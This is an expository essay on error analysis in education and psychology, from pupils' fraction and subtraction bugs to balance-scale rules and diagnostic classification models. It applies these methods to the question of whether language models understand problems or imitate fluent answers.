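# Reading the structure of a model's errors to tell understanding apart from fluent imitation

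## What mistakes can show that a score cannot

Error analysis uses what a solver gets wrong, and how, as evidence of the method behind its answers. Psychologists and teachers developed it largely by studying schoolchildren's arithmetic. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs answer many questions correctly, but people disagree over whether they work the answers out or produce text that only resembles worked-out answers. Counting correct answers does little to settle this, because both accounts predict many correct answers and differ in the mistakes they predict.

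Two pupils, Nora and Tom, each get five answers right on a test of ten fraction additions. Five of the questions use fractions with the same denominator (the bottom number), as in 1/5 + 2/5, and five use fractions with different denominators, as in 1/2 + 1/3. Nora gets every same-denominator question right. On the rest she always adds the tops and adds the bottoms, so her answer to 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5. Tom's mistakes are scattered across the test and have nothing visible in common.

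If both pupils are then given 1/4 + 2/3, where the right answer is 11/12, Nora will write 3/7, and anyone who has looked at her test can predict it. Tom will be right about half the time, and nobody can predict what he will write when he is wrong. On 3/7 + 2/7, Nora will be right, and Tom will again have about an even chance. Someone who knew only their scores would give both pupils a 50 per cent chance on each new sum. That forecast is wrong for Nora every time, because her chance is always either zero or close to 100 per cent. The pupils also need different help, since Nora has to unlearn one mistake and Tom may need only a quieter room.

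Tom is very unlikely to have produced Nora's paper by bad luck. Suppose he misses half of all sums, independently of one another, and one in ten of his wrong answers is the one Nora's method gives. His chance of giving the same wrong answer as Nora is then 1/20 on any one sum with different denominators, and (1/20)⁵, or about one in three million, on all five. His most likely score, however, is five out of ten.

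Real children make Nora's mistake. Jones, in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, describes pupils of ten and eleven who wrote 3/9 where the answer was 5/6. *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* attributes the mistake to a "natural number bias", the habit of treating the top and bottom of a fraction as two ordinary whole numbers. Nora's method can never work for positive fractions, because its result lies between the two fractions (or equals them, if they are the same), while their sum is greater than both. Her perfect consistency is an idealisation, though, since *Individual differences in fraction arithmetic learning* lists consistency as one of the ways children differ.

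Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989), in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, granted that tests are easy to give and good at predicting academic success, but objected that a score summarises behaviour without describing what the person knows. The same problem arises when comparing machines with people. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* points out that accuracy alone can give the false impression that two solvers process a problem alike.

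### Slips, bugs and misconceptions

If Tom knows how to add fractions but keeps losing his place, his mistakes are slips. A slip is an occasional mistake in carrying out a correct procedure; *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) describes it as doing something one did not intend to do. Nora's mistake is a bug, a systematic mistake that comes from faithfully following a wrong procedure. For Brown and VanLehn, to say that a pupil has a certain bug is to predict both which problems she will miss and the digits of her wrong answers. They wanted the bug to account for a whole test before they would say it existed.

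A misconception is a stable false belief about a subject that produces predictable wrong answers. Langley and colleagues distinguish it from a bug, which is a fault in a procedure that could be fixed by editing a step. Nora's bug is "add the tops, add the bottoms". She might do this because she believes a fraction is a pair of separate whole numbers, and that belief should lead to other errors too. For instance, she might think 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4. A pupil who had simply memorised the wrong procedure would have no reason to think so.

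Langley and colleagues suspected that bugs generally come from misconceptions, though they acknowledged experimental evidence against the idea. Other writers distinguish the two less sharply. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "misconception" to any systematic error that reflects a conceptual misunderstanding. Test writers have long used such errors in multiple-choice questions, where 2/5 makes a good distractor, a wrong option that attracts people with a known misconception.

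Telling slips from bugs is harder than the definitions suggest. In *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) describe a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. At first the researchers thought so too. Asked to add 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. So 5 + 8 = 13 gave him a 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 = 17 gave another 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. His errors had seemed random because the adults hadn't found his rule, and Tom, too, may have a rule that nobody has spotted.

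### Imitation and tracking

A language model takes in text and continues it. Developers build one by running an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a network of numbers, which they adjust until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Further training turns the model into a helpful assistant, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Embers of Autoregression* that the much longer prediction phase does more to shape its basic nature.

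A program that learns from text can get right answers without doing arithmetic. The line "1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6" appears on many web pages, and a program could write 5/6 after the equals sign because that is what usually comes there. Given 7/14 + 5/15, which is the same sum in less familiar numbers, the same program would have little to copy, but it would probably still write something that looks like a fraction. Fluent imitation means producing answers that resemble correct ones because similar text was common in training, without working through the problem. Nora's mistake is also common on the web, so even an answer of 2/5 might be copied.

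Whether actual models work like this is a separate question. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare the extreme form of this suspicion to "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in a gigantic table. They think this picture of language models is increasingly untenable. Training a model to predict text determines little about how it does so, and one good way to predict the answer to a sum is to add. Leading models now add simple fractions easily, so the dispute is now about harder questions, but sums are still a useful example because anyone can check them.

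A solver tracks the problem if its answers change when the facts that determine the right answer change, and stay the same when anything else changes. A minimal pair, two questions that differ in only one feature, tests for this. If 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 1/2 + 1/4, the right answer drops from 5/6 to 3/4, so the solver's answer should change. If it becomes 2/4 + 1/3, the amounts are the same, so the answer should stay the same, but Nora's goes from 2/5 to 3/7. She responds reliably to the numerals and not to the amounts they stand for, which describes her trouble more exactly than "cannot add fractions". Tom fails differently, giving different answers to the same question.

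Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, give a formal definition close to this one. Write τ(p) for what a prompt p is really asking, and π(·|p) for the spread of answers that a model gives to it. Their two conditions are

- consistency: if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(·|p) = π(·|q);
- sensitivity: if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(·|p) ≠ π(·|q).

Since real answers never match this exactly, Kunievsky and Evans divide the variation in a model's answers into a share due to changes of purpose, a share due to phrasing, and a remainder that persists when the prompt stays the same. Most of Tom's variation would fall in the remainder. Kunievsky and Evans make their matched prompts by translating a prompt through several languages and back into English, which produces only paraphrases. Nora would do well on these, and it would take a pair like 1/2 and 2/4 to catch her.

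Neither condition requires correct answers, and tracking the problem does not guarantee them. A solver whose every answer was exactly one hundredth too high would track the problem perfectly and score zero.

Tracking also concerns only behaviour, and some philosophers require more. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands something when it contains an internal model that follows real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Memorised cases do not count. Part of the difference is compression. A hypothesis H about data D captures a pattern only if L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D), meaning that the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained take less space to write down than the data alone. A table of the sums of all pairs of proper fractions with denominators up to ten needs 1,035 entries, while the rule a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/bd covers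 all of them and every other pair of fractions. Freeborn adds that compression is not enough, since a system can compress accidental patterns in its training data, and that understanding comes in degrees.

Neither this fuller account nor the behavioural definition requires linguistic meaning or conscious awareness. John Searle's Chinese Room shows how much they leave out. A person in a room, who reads no Chinese, answers Chinese questions by following a vast rule book. If the book is good enough, the room's answers track every problem put to it. Searle held that the person still understands no Chinese, and a common reply is that the room as a whole does. No pattern of mistakes could settle the disagreement, because the room makes none. Error analysis cannot show whether a model has experiences or whether its words mean anything to it.

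A test can reveal the structure of a solver's errors: which items it gets wrong, which wrong answers it gives, and how these vary with wording and repetition. The failed items distinguish Nora, who misses sums with different denominators, from an imitator, who misses sums with unusual numbers. The wrong answers often give more information, which is lost if items are only marked wrong. A pupil who answers 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 and one who answers with 4/6 are both wrong, very likely for different reasons.

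Repeating a question separates bugs from slips in people, but with language models this method needs care. A model usually picks each word by a weighted random draw. Without that randomness, it will tend to repeat its earlier answer, even an arbitrary one, so rewording the question is a better test.

### Four views of what errors show

The oldest view is that systematic errors reveal the rule the solver followed. Brown and VanLehn argued this for children's subtraction, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) extends it to abstract puzzles, using short programs to represent the rules behind people's wrong answers.

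McCoy and colleagues start instead from the task a model is trained on. They expect a model to do better when the text involved is common, even on problems where that doesn't affect the correct answer. Those who take the argument further than McCoy and colleagues do would treat errors that follow the statistics of text as signs of imitation.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model could pass an exam and still lack the concept being tested. Exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, which good questions are designed to catch. The same questions could miss a model's misunderstanding if it is one that no person has.

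Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that people, too, solve one version of a problem and fail another with the same structure. If so, uneven and content-sensitive errors are weak evidence of whether a model lacks something that people have.

The last two views disagree on a factual question, whether models fail where people fail, though each could be right about different tasks. The view that errors reveal rules depends more on errors being stable, because a supposed bug that disappears when the question is asked again was probably a slip. The view built on text statistics allows for some variation, provided that rarity still predicts where the failures occur. These two views are also less opposed than they look, since "give the most familiar answer" is itself a rule that an observer could recover from enough errors.

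Mistakes may not be enough to identify the procedure inside a model at all. Nora's rule gives 2/5, but so does copying the answer from a page about her mistake. More questions will separate those two, but other procedures may give the same answers to every question anyone has thought to ask. Studdiford and Lupyan concede a similar problem with their own evidence, since inconsistent answers could come from pattern matching or from a sound abstract ability that appears only some of the time.

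All of this assumes that we know the correct answers. Nora is wrong because the answer is 5/6, but nobody has an answer key for whether to break a promise to spare a friend's feelings. An evaluator can still change a single fact in the story and see whether the model's verdict changes, though people will disagree about which facts should change it.

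## The view that systematic mistakes reveal the rule being followed

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget began his career around 1920 by trying out intelligence tests on Paris schoolchildren, and he found their wrong answers more interesting than their scores. Children of about the same age tended to make the same kinds of mistakes. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) report that preschool children who are shown six roses and four tulips, and asked whether there are more roses or more flowers, usually answer more roses. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe another of Piaget's tasks. A three-year-old agrees that two glasses hold the same amount of water, watches someone pour one of them into a wider glass, and then says that the wider glass has less. The child seems to judge by height alone. If so, the child should also say that a narrower glass has more,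 a mistake that a merely confused child would have no reason to make.

### Siegler's balance scale

Robert Siegler (1976) turned this way of reading mistakes into a test that anyone could score. He borrowed one of Piaget's tasks, a balance scale with evenly spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter puts some identical weights on one peg on each side while a block holds the scale still, and the child predicts which side will go down, or whether the scale will balance. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the middle. The side with the larger product, or torque, goes down. Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules:

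- Rule I: compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
- Rule II: compare the numbers of weights, and look at distance only if they are equal.
- Rule III: always look at both, and guess if they point in opposite directions.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

He then chose six types of problem on which these rules give different results. In the last three types, one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out. Three weights on the second peg against one weight on the fifth is a conflict-weight problem, because 3 × 2 is greater than 1 × 5 and the side with more weights goes down. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce, as set out in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996). The last row converts the percentages into an expected score on a test with four problems of each type.

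| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (both sides identical) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight (only the weights differ) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance (only the distances differ) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight (more weights wins) | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance (greater distance wins) | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance (the scale balances) | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
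| Expected score out of 24 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

On conflict-weight problems, children who understand more do worse. A child using Rule I gets them all right because the side with more weights goes down. A child using Rule III has noticed that distance always matters but doesn't know how to combine it with weight, so the child guesses among three answers and gets 33 per cent right.

The total scores don't show this progress, because Rules II and III both lead to an expected score of 16, but the mistakes differ. The Rule II child misses all eight conflict-distance and conflict-balance problems by picking the side with more weights every time. The Rule III child also misses about eight, but they could be any of the twelve conflict problems, and the wrong answers have no common direction.

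Siegler counted children as using a rule if at least 21 of their 24 answers matched it. By that standard, McClelland and Jenkins report, about 90 per cent of the children fitted one of the four rules. Someone guessing at random would match Rule I this well about once in 16 million tests, so luck cannot explain the result, but it is harder to tell whether something other than a rule could.

### BUGGY and the choice of problems

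Four rules are enough for a balance scale, but school subtraction has many more steps and ways to go wrong. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) built a computer program, BUGGY, to search through them. It represents subtraction as a network of smaller skills, such as borrowing or finding the difference in one column, and each skill has a correct version and several faulty ones. Swapping in a faulty version produces a complete procedure that gives a specific answer to every problem, which the program compares with a pupil's answer. Brown and Burton applied it to about 20,000 items from some 1,300 pupils.

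Suppose a pupil answers 253 − 118 with 145 instead of 135. She may have subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, getting 8 − 3 = 5 in the units. Or she may have borrowed to make 13 − 8 = 5 and then forgotten to reduce the 5 in the tens column. Both bugs give 145, so a teacher who sees only this problem would have to guess which lesson the pupil needs. The problem 254 − 118 would distinguish them, because the first bug gives 144 and the second gives 146.

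The first problem can't distinguish the two bugs because its digits differ by five. When the top digit *t* is smaller than the bottom digit *b*, a pupil with the first bug writes *b* − *t* and a pupil with the second writes 10 + *t* − *b*. These answers are equal exactly when the digits differ by five, which is true of one in nine of the digit pairs that call for borrowing. A teacher who puts only one or two borrowing problems on a test could therefore easily pick one that doesn't distinguish the bugs. Problems that need no borrowing never do, since pupils with either bug get them right.

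Balance-scale tests can mislead in the same way, because some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. With four weights on the second peg against two on the third, adding gives 6 against 5 and multiplying gives 8 against 6, so both methods pick the same side. A child who adds would seem to have mastered the task if the test contained only such problems. With three weights on the second peg against one on the fifth, adding gives 5 against 6 but multiplying gives 6 against 5, so the child picks the wrong side.

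A well-diagnosed bug can also explain mistakes in other work. The boy whose addition had seemed random made the same mistake when he multiplied, writing down the carried digit and dropping the other. Brown and colleagues found that when he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 in the first column of a longer problem, he wrote 4. The bug also explained his wrong answer to a word problem about a family's car journey. He had correctly turned the story into 2975 + 1828, but his teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too.

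### Which bugs should occur

A list of bugs doesn't explain why children have these bugs and not others. Brown and VanLehn noted that a researcher can produce almost any mistake by choosing the right edit to a model of correct subtraction. Informal stories about where bugs come from help a little. For instance, a pupil might borrow in every column because a teacher had set a long run of examples that all required borrowing. But Brown and VanLehn wanted a theory that would generate all the bugs children have but no star-bugs, their term for procedures so absurd that experienced diagnosticians agree no child will ever follow them.

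In their repair theory, a pupil starts with an incomplete procedure and follows it until it calls for a step that cannot be carried out. Brown and VanLehn call this an impasse. A computer program would stop there, but a child who has a worksheet to finish will usually improvise. Take a pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero, and give her 305 − 108, which is 197. She needs to borrow for the units, but the tens digit is 0 and she knows that she can't reduce it. She might

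- skip the reduction and carry on, which gives 207;
- take the one from the 3 instead, leaving the zero as it is, which gives 107; or
- give up on borrowing and take 5 from 8, which gives 203.

Researchers have found all three bugs in real children. A single gap in a pupil's knowledge, worked around in three different ways, explains bugs that would otherwise be catalogued as unrelated.

Brown and VanLehn limited both halves of the process. Deletion principles determine which parts of the correct procedure can be missing, and "critics" rule out repairs that would look wrong even to the pupil, such as one that leaves a blank in the middle of the answer. They also assumed that the choice of repair depends only on the procedure and the impasse, not on how the procedure came to be incomplete. They then had a computer delete each part of the correct subtraction procedure in turn, apply the repairs,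 run the resulting procedures on a test and compare the answers with those of known bugs. The deletions are only a way of listing incomplete procedures, since a pupil may never have learned the missing part.

This makes the theory much easier to refute than a catalogue, because both a predicted star-bug and an observed bug that it cannot generate count against it. Brown and VanLehn admitted that the theory did not yet fit the evidence as well as they would have liked. They considered the repair half adequate but not the deletion half.

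### Building misconceptions into a test

BUGGY needs a computer and a skill with clear steps. Physics teachers have a simpler method, the concept inventory, which is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers each express a common misconception. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. One of its questions is about a heavy truck that hits a small car. By Newton's third law the two push on each other equally hard, but many students choose the option in which the truck pushes harder. That choice points to a belief that should also lead to mistakes on the inventory's other questions about unequal bodies. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer drew the wrong answers from what students had said and written in earlier research.

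The drawback is that students can only choose misconceptions that the test writers thought of. A student with a new one has to pick the nearest option or guess. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined similar complaints that Siegler's method ignores other rules people use and that its multiple-choice format misrepresents their level of thinking. Each balance problem has only three possible answers, so children who reason quite differently will often give the same one.

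### Three objections

Michael Orey and John Burton (1992; not the Burton of BUGGY) objected that diagnostic systems of this kind failed to diagnose about half the children. If half of all pupils have no identifiable bug, inferring rules from mistakes may work only for pupils whose mistakes follow a clear pattern.

Some of the missing half may have bugs hidden by careless slips. Suppose a pupil consistently follows one wrong procedure but slips on one problem in twenty. On a fifteen-problem test, her answers have only a 46 per cent chance of matching her bug exactly. A program can allow for slips, but the more it allows, the more easily it will match a pupil to the wrong bug. Kikumi Tatsuoka's "rule space" was an early attempt to handle this statistically. Other pupils may have bugs that nobody has catalogued, but there can't be very many of these pupils, because Brown and VanLehn found few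 new bugs once they had analysed several thousand tests. The remaining pupils change their method during the test or have no method.

The second objection is that pupils change methods, and a bug that is there on Monday and gone on Tuesday looks like a poor explanation of anything. Repair theory has a good reply for some of these cases. A pupil who can't borrow from zero might write 207 today and 107 tomorrow because she reaches the same impasse and gets round it differently, so her bug changes while the gap in her knowledge remains. This reply is testable, which is a point in its favour. If it is right, her answers should vary only within the small family of repairs to that impasse, and an answer from outside the family would count against it.

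Children use some balance scale rules more consistently than others. McClelland and Jenkins note that in Siegler's own retests, children who had used Rule II often changed rules. Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task*, tested 905 people aged 5 to 19 and found both consistent and inconsistent use of rules. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, reviewed the evidence for each rule. Children who used Rule I used it on different parts of the same test, while some children alternated between Rule II and Rule III. They doubted that Rule III was a proper rule, which seems fair because it consists partly of guessing. The claim that mistakes reveal a rule is therefore well supported for Rule I and weak for Rule III, even though Siegler's scoring treats the two alike.

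The third objection is that the rules may only be an observer's description of the answers, not something the child follows. A falling stone's motion fits an equation without the stone using one, and a child's answers might fit Rule I in the same way. Ferretti and Butterfield (1986) found that children were more often right when the difference between the two torques was larger, even among problems of the same type. Schmidt and Ling explain that the same child could therefore be placed in a higher stage if tested on problems with large differences than if tested on problems with small ones. Someone who strictly followed Rule I or II would treat all problems of one type alike. Defenders of the rules reply that the effect appears only when the difference is extreme, while their opponents see a trend across the whole range in the same data.

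Jansen and colleagues answer the objection by requiring more than a match between answers and rule. Among other things, the behaviour should recur on other parts of the test, it should change abruptly when one rule replaces another, and a second measure, such as response time, should be consistent with the answers. Children whose answers suggested they were using Rule II took unexpectedly long over conflict problems, although under that rule they should stop as soon as they see that the weights differ. They were apparently paying some attention to distance, and Jansen and colleagues accept that the definition of Rule II needs adjusting.

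Even perfect data can fit two different rules. Some children who seem to add weight and distance may instead imagine moving the larger pile outwards, removing one weight for each peg it moves, until the distances match. Each move takes one from the weights and adds one to the distance, so the total stays the same and the method always gives the same answer as adding. Language models' mistakes when adding numbers present the same problem.

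### Comparing children with a neural network

In 1989 James McClelland described a small neural network that seemed to follow Siegler's rules without containing them. A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections whose strengths change with practice. This one had twenty input units, one for each possible number of weights and one for each possible distance on each side of the scale. The input did not indicate that three weights lie between two and four. The weight units fed into two intermediate units, and the distance units fed into another two. All four intermediate units fed into two output units, one for each side of the scale. If one output exceeded the other by more than about a third of the full range, McClelland counted that side as the network's prediction. Otherwise he counted the answer as "balance".

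During training, the program compared the network's answer to each problem with the correct one and adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error. Problems with equal distances came up five or ten times as often as the others, on the assumption that children see more of the effects of weight than of distance. The connections for weight therefore grew first, and the answers matched Rule I. The connections for distance were growing too, but they did not yet separate the outputs enough to change an answer. Once they did so on problems with equal weights, the answers matched Rule II. With further growth, distance began to determine the answers to some conflict problems, and the network's answers came to match Rule III and at times Rule IV.

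McClelland and Jenkins report that, excluding the start of training, the network met Siegler's criteria for one of the rules on 85 per cent of tests, close to the children's 90 per cent. Yet the program contained no instruction to compare the weights first, and its apparent jumps from rule to rule came from smooth growth passing a threshold. Siegler's scoring could not distinguish this from real rule-following. Schmidt and Ling later got the same sequence of stages, along with the effect of torque differences, from a program that does build explicit decision rules, so the sequence fits either kind of mechanism.

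Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, looked for a difference with a more exacting test. Latent class analysis assumes that a population is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer to each problem. If there are *C* groups, the probability of a whole set of answers r₁, …, rₙ is

P(r₁, …, rₙ) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁|c) × … × P(rₙ|c),

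where the sum runs over the groups *c*. The analyst tries different numbers of groups and checks how well each version fits. On four distance problems, for example, children who use Rule I should get none right and children who use Rule II should get all four, apart from slips, so the scores should pile up at the two ends. If children differed only in how much attention they paid to distance, many would score one, two or three. Siegler had fixed his four rules and his cut-off in advance, whereas this method can find rules that nobody has proposed, and it can also fail to fit.

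Jansen and van der Maas applied it to the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8 and to answers from McClelland's network. The statistical models fitted the pupils' answers, but only some of the groups matched Siegler's rules. No group had mastered the correct rule, and the rules that children use in the transitional period were hard to identify. The network had passed Siegler's test at nearly the children's rate, but the models did not fit its answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not characterise its behaviour.

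People who build such networks questioned latent class analysis. Shultz and Takane (2007) wrote *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* in response to a later paper that had used the method to criticize another network, in part for showing rules that children do not have. They argued that the method tends to find small, unreliable groups, which researchers should discount. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied that Siegler's scoring is itself a very restricted form of latent class analysis, so going back to it would be no improvement.

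Schapiro and McClelland argued in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009) that latent class analysis is a doubtful way to find out whether separate groups exist, because it describes any data as a set of separate groups. They looked instead at an experiment in which Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children a series of distance problems where the gap in distance grew and then shrank. A child who discovers a rule as the gap grows should keep using it for at least part of the time the gap shrinks, while a child who merely finds large gaps easier to notice should return to wrong answers at the same gap where the correct ones began. Only 26 children switched to correct answers and stayed there, 7 switched back late, and 11 switched back at the same gap. Nine children also made a lasting switch in a control test where the gap never changed.

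Schapiro and McClelland added some random variation to the network and let it keep learning from its own answers during the test. It then reproduced nearly all of the children's results, although a few children made larger jumps than it typically did. This shows that a gradual learner can appear to change abruptly. It doesn't show how many children actually learn gradually, since so few of them changed during the test.

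The contrast between children and network may also depend on how the children are tested. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) compared a paper test with an online game that had a twenty-second limit, rewards, and feedback after every answer. On the paper test, models based on distinct rules fitted best, and 36 per cent of the children responded to weight alone. In the game only 4 per cent did, the groups resembled none of the familiar rules except, loosely, Rule III, and children did better when the difference in torque was larger. Many of the players had already answered hundreds of these problems, so practice may explain part of the difference. Even so, if Jansen and van der Maas had tested children with a game like this one, they might have found it much harder to tell the network from the children.

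## Statistical models that infer skills and misconceptions from answers

Latent class analysis sorts people into groups, and the researcher then works out what each group knows. With a diagnostic classification model (also called a "cognitive diagnosis model"), the researcher first lists the skills each question requires, and the model then estimates which of those skills each person has. Kikumi Tatsuoka, a specialist in educational testing at the University of Illinois, began this line of work around 1980 with pupils who were learning to add and subtract negative numbers.

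### From single rules to rule space

BUGGY relied on a complete map of the steps in subtraction. In *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues (1980) doubted that one map could cover every pupil, because pupils who had learned by different methods made different mistakes. They split each answer into two decisions: how to combine the sizes of the two numbers, and which sign to write in front. They listed three options for the first and six for the second, giving 18 rules.

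Suppose a pupil answers −5 + 6 with 11. He has added the sizes, but the plus sign could be the sign of the number that is larger in size, the sign of the second number, or the sign he always writes. Then he answers 7 + (−9) with 16. The −9 is both larger in size and second, so the first two explanations would give −16, and only the last one fits. Of the 18 rules, only "add the sizes and write plus" gives both answers, and it predicts that he will answer −3 + (−4) with 7.

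The same rule gives the correct answer, 7, for 3 + 4. Tatsuoka and colleagues called such answers "false corrects" and found that in some cases they made up as many as 27 of the 64 answers on a test. A pupil could therefore score 42 per cent using only a wrong rule.

This kind of matching needs pupils to use the same rule throughout. When 180 seventh-graders took a computerised version of the test, quite a number switched rules partway through, sometimes from the right rule to a wrong one. Slips also spoil the match, and Tatsuoka (1987) dealt with them in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* by a method she called rule space.

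She represented each rule by the pattern of right and wrong answers it produces. In one study, about 3 per cent of the seventh- and eighth-graders borrowed in mixed-number subtraction by taking one from the whole number and adding ten to the top of the fraction. This correctly turns 3 1/10 into 2 11/10, but it turns 3 1/5 into 2 11/5 instead of 2 6/5. On a test with one borrowing problem in tenths and one in fifths, this rule produces the pattern (right, wrong).

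Tatsuoka then reduced each pattern to two numbers. The first is the pupil's overall ability, θ. It comes from item response theory, a standard method in testing that places people and questions on one scale. The chance that a pupil answers question *j* correctly is

P_j(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7a_j(θ − b_j))),

where b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is how sharply it separates weaker pupils from stronger ones. The second number measures how unusual the pattern is for someone of that ability. It is a standardised version of

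f(x) = Σ (P_j − x_j)(P_j − P̄),

where x_j is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P̄ is the average of the P_j. Take two pupils who each get two of four questions right, and whose chances of success on the four are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the first pupil gets the two easiest right, f is −0.20. If the second gets the two hardest right, f is 0.60. The second pupil has the same score but is much more likely to be following a strange rule.

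The method plots every rule as a point on a plane, with ability along one axis and the unusualness of the answers along the other. Pupils who follow a rule sometimes slip, so their points form a cloud around the rule's point. The method assigns a new pupil to the rule whose cloud most plausibly contains her. Tatsuoka (1986) sorted answers to a 38-item test of fraction addition into 34 groups of misconceptions, and Tatsuoka later built a library of 39 rules for a 40-item test of fraction subtraction. The clouds are wide. By her calculation, the answers of a pupil following one of the subtraction rules would most often differ from the rule's answers on six of the 40 questions.

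A good way to test a diagnosis is to base the pupil's teaching on it and see whether the errors stop. *A Psychometrically Sound Cognitive Diagnostic Model* (1992) tested diagnoses this way and reported that they led to quick remedies with little effort. According to Teachers College's *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, the College Board later began using Tatsuoka's method to break SAT results down into narrower skills.

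Rule space gained this tolerance for slips but lost some of the evidence used in the 1980 study. It records only that the pupil was wrong, not that he wrote 11. Two of the subtraction bugs described earlier are taking the smaller digit from the larger and forgetting to reduce the tens after borrowing. A pupil with either bug gets every problem that needs borrowing wrong and every other problem right. The two bugs therefore occupy the same point in rule space, even though they usually produce different wrong answers.

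### The Q-matrix

Thirty-nine rules are too many to invent one at a time, so Tatsuoka derived them from a table of ones and zeros that shows which skills each question requires. Researchers call this table a Q-matrix. If a pupil lacks one skill and has the rest, she should fail exactly the questions with a 1 in that column. Here is a Q-matrix for three questions about fractions:

| Question | Skill A: add fractions with the same denominator | Skill B: rewrite a fraction with a new denominator |
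|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 = ?/6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

With two skills there are four possible profiles: neither, A only, B only and both. With *k* skills there are 2^k, unless some skills are prerequisites for others. Gierl, Leighton and Hunka explain how prerequisites reduce this number in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*. If three skills form a chain in which each requires the one before it, only four of the eight profiles can occur. Gierl and colleagues also stress that the rest of the method depends on identifying the skills correctly.

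That is hard even for simple arithmetic, because the skills a question needs depend on the method used to solve it. To work out 3 1/5 − 1 3/5, one pupil subtracts the whole numbers and the fractions separately, and has to borrow. Another converts the problem to 16/5 − 8/5 and doesn't need to borrow. Tatsuoka warned that two experts who use different methods may produce entirely different Q-matrices. The table works for any subject where someone can list the requirements, even the moral considerations that a dilemma calls for, but the list always assumes a way of solving the problem.

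### The DINA model

Most later work uses the Q-matrix without the plane. The basic statistical model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", which papers usually credit to Junker and Sijtsma (2001), in *Cognitive Assessment Models with Few Assumptions*. Write α_k = 1 if a person has skill *k* and 0 if not, and q_jk for the entry in the Q-matrix. Then

η_j = Π α_k^(q_jk)

equals 1 if the person has every skill that question *j* needs, and 0 if even one is missing. The chance of a right answer is

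P(right) = (1 − s_j)^(η_j) × g_j^(1 − η_j).

The slip rate, s_j, is the chance that someone with all the skills that question j requires gets it wrong. The guess rate, g_j, is the chance that someone who lacks at least one of those skills gets it right. Both terms cover more than their names suggest. For example, a correct answer reached by a faulty rule counts as a guess, even if the pupil followed the rule carefully.

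Suppose s = 0.1 and g = 0.2 for all three fraction questions, and that all four profiles are equally likely before the test. One pupil gets the first question right and the other two wrong. Another gets only 1/2 + 1/3 right. For each profile, multiply the chances of the three answers, then divide by the total over all four profiles:

| Profile | Chance of (right, wrong, wrong) | Probability given those answers | Chance of (wrong, wrong, right) | Probability given those answers |
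|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 | 0.18 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.76 |
| A only | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 | 0.79 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.09 |
| B only | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 | 0.05 |

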